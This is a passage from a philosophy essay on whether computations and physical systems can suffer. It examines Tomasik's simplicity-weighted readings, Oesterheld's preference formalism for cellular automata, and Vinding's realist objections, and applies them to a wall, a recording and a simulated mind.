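Tomasik defends this view by comparing minds with tables. Putnam, Searle and Bishop use triviality arguments to deny that a mind is just a computation. But we can find a table in any large block of stone by imagining the rest carved away, and nobody concludes that being a table must involve more than structure. We call some objects tables because it is natural to see them that way, and Tomasik thinks we should treat programs and minds similarly.

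This is a good answer to the claim that a concept is useless if we can stretch it to cover everything. It is less convincing about pain, because it makes no difference to a table whether we call it one. On his website, Reducing Suffering, Tomasik anticipates an objector who is certain that it feels like something to be her. He replies that he is also certain there is a table in her kitchen, although "table" isn't a basic category of physics. His reply shows that we can be certain of things that fall under vague concepts, but not that her pain depends on a concept.

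### When a contorted reading promises too much

Suppose a server has a plain reading with a 40-bit rule and a value of −10. It also has a contorted reading with a 60-bit rule and a value of +1,000,000. The 20 extra bits divide the contorted reading's weight by 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. If we give the plain reading a weight of 1, the total is

−10 + 1,000,000 / 1,048,576 ≈ −10 + 0.95 = −9.05.

The server still counts as suffering, and rescaling the weights to add up to 1 hardly changes the result. But if the contorted reading has a value of one billion, it contributes about +954, and the total becomes about +944. We would then have to keep the server running for the sake of happiness that exists only under the contorted reading.

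A larger penalty per bit wouldn't control contorted readings unless values were also limited. Each extra bit halves the weight, but a few extra bits can specify an enormously larger number, such as 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰. A slightly longer rule can specify a larger number still, so the weighted sum may not converge. If every value lies between −1,000 and 1,000, readings with a combined weight of one millionth can contribute at most 0.001 in either direction.

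Tomasik gives a reason to expect such a limit. He discusses the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's question of whether a program would feel infinite pleasure if a fault put the computer's special code for infinity into its reward register. Tomasik points out that the program would behave just as it would with a large enough finite reward. He also suggests that pleasure requires "hedonic work", the many things a brain has to do to produce it, so more pleasure would take more computation and not just a larger number. He calls this speculative, but it would set a limit for the server. The server goes through a limited number of physical states in a minute, and each state of a computation normally needs its own physical state, so the server could not do unlimited hedonic work in that time under any reading.

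### When simple computations take over

The weights also cause trouble at the other extreme, because they favour very simple computations. Suppose reading a mind in a brain takes 1,000 bits, but reading a machine that moves from one state to another takes only 10. The machine then gets 2⁹⁹⁰, or about 10²⁹⁸, times the mind's weight. Even when we are judging a single brain, the machine will matter more than the mind unless the machine's value is less than one part in 10²⁹⁸ of the mind's.

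The number of simple systems makes this worse. Reducing Suffering's *Is There Suffering in Fundamental Physics?* puts the number of hydrogen atoms in the observable universe at about 10⁸⁰. If each had 10⁻⁷⁰ of a person's sentience, together they would matter as much as ten billion people.

Tomasik considers two responses. One is to make V very small for simple computations. The other is to accept that simple computations dominate, and that most of the world's suffering may be in basic physics. He was sceptical of this conclusion at first but came to embrace it.

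Making V very small may not be enough. Tomasik estimates that computation by intelligent beings could last at most 10²⁰⁰ years, whereas random fluctuations in empty space might continue for 10 to the power 10 to the power 10⁵⁶ years. If those fluctuations have any ordinary small value, they will outweigh everything else. He mentions that some physicists doubt the fluctuations would happen, but the calculation still shows why it matters whether a value is tiny or exactly zero.

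In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Brian Tomasik* (2016), Luke Muehlhauser, then a research analyst at the grantmaker, argues that a system has no consciousness at all unless it has certain features that interact in the right way. Similarly, he says, someone who loves contemporary brutalist architecture in Ukraine has no reason to be slightly fond of sea slugs, even though the two aren't infinitely different. He calls Tomasik's position "pan-everythingism about everything". Tomasik replies that a machine built to maximise the number of tables would have to decide how far an electron counts as a table, because there are so many electrons. But the machine could decide that an electron doesn't count at all, and no fact about tables would make that decision wrong.

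Tomasik finds it unappealing to let physics dominate his practical decisions, so he divides his effort among several moral views, as if each had seats in a parliament. One split he finds plausible gives 10 percent of resources to higher animals, 25 percent to insects and similar creatures, 40 percent to future digital minds, and 25 percent to the most speculative cases, including physics. This is a sensible way to act under uncertainty, but it sets aside the result of the weighted sum without fixing the problem in the sum itself.

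### Swapping good and bad

Even if electrons matter, we don't know what would be good for them. Two electrons repel each other, which looks a little like avoidance. But Tomasik suggests that any net force, including an attractive one, might count as dissatisfaction.

The same difficulty can arise with a more complicated agent. Suppose an agent has two inner states, S and T. State S leads to output X, and state T leads to output Y.

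| Part of the agent | Original reading | Reversed reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State S | good | bad |
| State T | bad | good |
| Output X | approach | avoidance |
| Output Y | avoidance | approach |

Under both readings, good leads to approach and bad leads to avoidance. The agent's internal structure is the same, and the two rules are equally long. Suppose we value state T at −10 under the original reading and +10 under the reversed one. If the agent is in T, equal weights give a total of 0. If the reversed rule is one bit longer, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, and the total is about −3.3. This method could therefore give a woman in agony no weight, or only a third of the weight she should have.

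A system's physical material doesn't determine which reading of it is right. Some researchers think short bursts of dopamine in the brain signal that things have gone better than expected, and that bursts of serotonin signal the opposite. Tomasik points out that the two chemicals' roles could just as easily have been reversed.

Bodily effects do more to narrow the possible readings. If X turns the agent's wheels towards an object, X is approach, whatever we call it. We could still reverse our reading of the inner states alone, but the agent would then be seeking what feels bad. Tomasik considers a video-game character who runs away when shot. We could read him as loving bullets and running away to space them out and savour each one. Tomasik finds this reading strained, because creatures that flee from rewards are rare and nothing in the program computes a wish to savour bullets. Even on this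 reading, the character wouldn't want to be shot again yet.

Even if a simulation has no wheels or limbs, we can still tell approach from avoidance by where its agents go in the simulated space. Agents that approach an oak end up at the oak, while agents that avoid it can end up almost anywhere else. If we swapped the words, we would have to describe agents that gather around the oak as avoiding it.

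We could also use a signal's function to decide how to read it. Vinding (2016) observes in *Consciousness Realism* that threats to our survival generally feel unpleasant, and things that help us survive and reproduce generally feel pleasant. So if a signal evolved to keep an animal away from damage, we have good reason to read it as bad. This doesn't help with a creature that came together by chance, and for a program we would have to look at its designers' aims or its training.

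Good and bad states may also differ in their internal roles. Tomasik expects agony to involve attention fixed on its source, aversive memories, and attempts to escape even at the expense of other valuable things. If pleasure doesn't do all of this, a reading that swaps the two misdescribes how they work. This seems the best way to break the symmetry, since it requires neither a body nor a history, but it won't work for an agent whose good and bad states have mirror-image roles.

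Even if we know which of two outcomes is better for an agent, its choices may not show whether either one is bad. Suppose an agent always chooses the larger of two rewards, −1 over −8. If we add 100 to every reward, it chooses 99 over 92 and behaves exactly as before. The learning agent discussed earlier gave us more evidence, because it kept acts with some rewards and dropped acts with others.

Nothing seems to break the symmetry between good and bad readings of an electron. If each good reading has an equally short bad one, the two cancel and 10⁸⁰ atoms add up to zero, which could help with the problem of simple computations. But they don't cancel for someone who, like Tomasik, gives suffering more weight than happiness.

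### What does a pattern want?

*Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Oesterheld, 2015) starts from preferences instead of feelings. Preference utilitarianism is the view that we should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible. To apply it, we need to know who has preferences and what those preferences are, but a purely physical description of the world doesn't list them.

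Oesterheld uses cellular automata as simple worlds. These are systems of cells, often arranged in a grid, that change state by a fixed rule. Any pattern on a finite set of cells might be an agent. A utility function u gives a number to each possible history of the whole world, and Oesterheld uses Bayes' theorem to estimate how likely u is to be the goal of a pattern s:

P(u | s) ∝ P(s | u) × P(u).

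P(u) is higher for simpler utility functions. P(s | u) is the probability that an approximately rational agent who wanted to maximise u would choose the pattern s. The pattern's welfare is the average value of the actual history under all possible utility functions, weighted by their probabilities. The world's total welfare is the sum of the welfare of every pattern at every time.

Suppose a pattern of 30 cells repairs a nearby block whenever something damages it. With two states per cell, there are about a billion possible patterns, so someone with no goal would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of picking this one. Suppose also that someone who wanted the block intact would be a thousand times more likely to pick it, and someone who wanted the block destroyed a thousand times less likely.

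| Possible goal | Prior probability | Probability of choosing the pattern | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the block intact | 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ | 99.2% |
| Destroy the block | 0.1 | 10⁻¹² | about 0.0001% |
| Nothing in particular | 0.8 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.8% |

So Oesterheld's method breaks the symmetry between good and bad. The utility functions are about what happens in the world, so renaming the pattern's outputs can't justify reading its goal in reverse. We have to assume that agents are approximately rational, because if an agent reliably did the opposite of what it wanted, we would infer its preferences backwards. We can't use the method to learn about feelings, such as whether the pattern suffers when the block breaks.

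Oesterheld suggests limiting utilities to a range such as 0 to 1, which avoids infinite values. But a world may contain infinitely many patterns over time, so the total can still grow without limit or depend on the order of addition. He also admits that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total.

Overlapping patterns are another difficulty, because the repairing pattern and the same pattern with one extra cell count as two separate structures. If there are 100 other cells nearby, 2¹⁰⁰ sets of cells contain the original pattern, and we would need some way of assigning probabilities that avoids counting one agent that many times.

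### If pain is a fact

In his essay, written partly in reply to Tomasik, Vinding holds that how an experience feels is a fact about the world, as physical pressure is. If someone is in agony, no outsider can change how the agony feels by interpreting her differently. He objects that on Tomasik's view, nobody is wrong to say that what you call suffering is really happiness.

The reversal problem shows why this objection matters. If weighting the readings equally gives a woman in agony a total of 0, Vinding can call that answer false. Tomasik can say only that the weights fit badly with other things we care about, such as her own reports. Most of us would agree with him about the weights, but whether she is in agony doesn't seem to depend on what we agree about.

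A realist can still use the sum by treating each reading's weight as the probability that it is correct. Tomasik says the weights are probabilities "in some sense". A total of 0 would then mean that we can't tell whether the woman is in agony or bliss, not that she feels nothing, and we would have a reason to look for more evidence. This seems a better use of the weights than letting them determine what she feels. But a realist would have to explain why shorter rules are more likely to identify real experiences.

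Realists, who think consciousness is an objective fact, also face the problem of simple systems. Tomasik points out that they should still give some probability to a particle's being conscious, and there are a great many particles. Vinding, in *Reasons to doubt that suffering is ontologically prevalent*, gives evidence that this probability should be very low. Suffering in animals depends on specific genes and neural structures, so we shouldn't expect it in systems with nothing like them. He compares suffering to wanting to attend a Taylor Swift concert in order to tell one's Instagram followers, a desire nobody would attribute to an electron.

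### A wall, a recording and a simulation

These views give us little reason to worry about the human minds that we can read into a wall by using a contorted rule. Tomasik gives such minds almost no weight, and because the rules used to find them don't predict what the wall will do next, we have no dependable way to help them. Vinding doubts that unorganised objects have complex experiences. Under Oesterheld's method, we should assign most of the probability to the wall having no particular goal, though we might assign some to a simple goal such as staying upright.

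The views differ more about a recording of a woman in agony. Tomasik isn't sure how much a static snapshot of a brain matters. He is more inclined to give moral weight to a chance arrangement of particles that briefly moves in the right way, and he doubts that unused branches of a program are essential. So he has some reason to avoid replaying her neural activity. Vinding questions whether a "movie" of brain activity could reproduce an experience. Oesterheld's method would probably assign few of the woman's preferences to a recording on a shelf, because the recording does almost nothing to bring about what she wanted.

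Tomasik gives Mara's simulation much more weight, since a short rule is enough to read it and the program carries out the steps. Vinding suspects that a simulated brain has no more experience than a simulated gas has pressure, but he says nobody can be confident either way. Oesterheld could attribute preferences to Mara if her program is good at bringing about what she wants. Her wish to protect the oak would be a goal about patterns in the computer's memory. Such a goal takes longer to describe than one about a real tree, so it starts with a lower probability. Someone who can't decide between these views could still remove the toothache from Mara's program, since that would take little effort and none of the views gives a good reason to leave it in.
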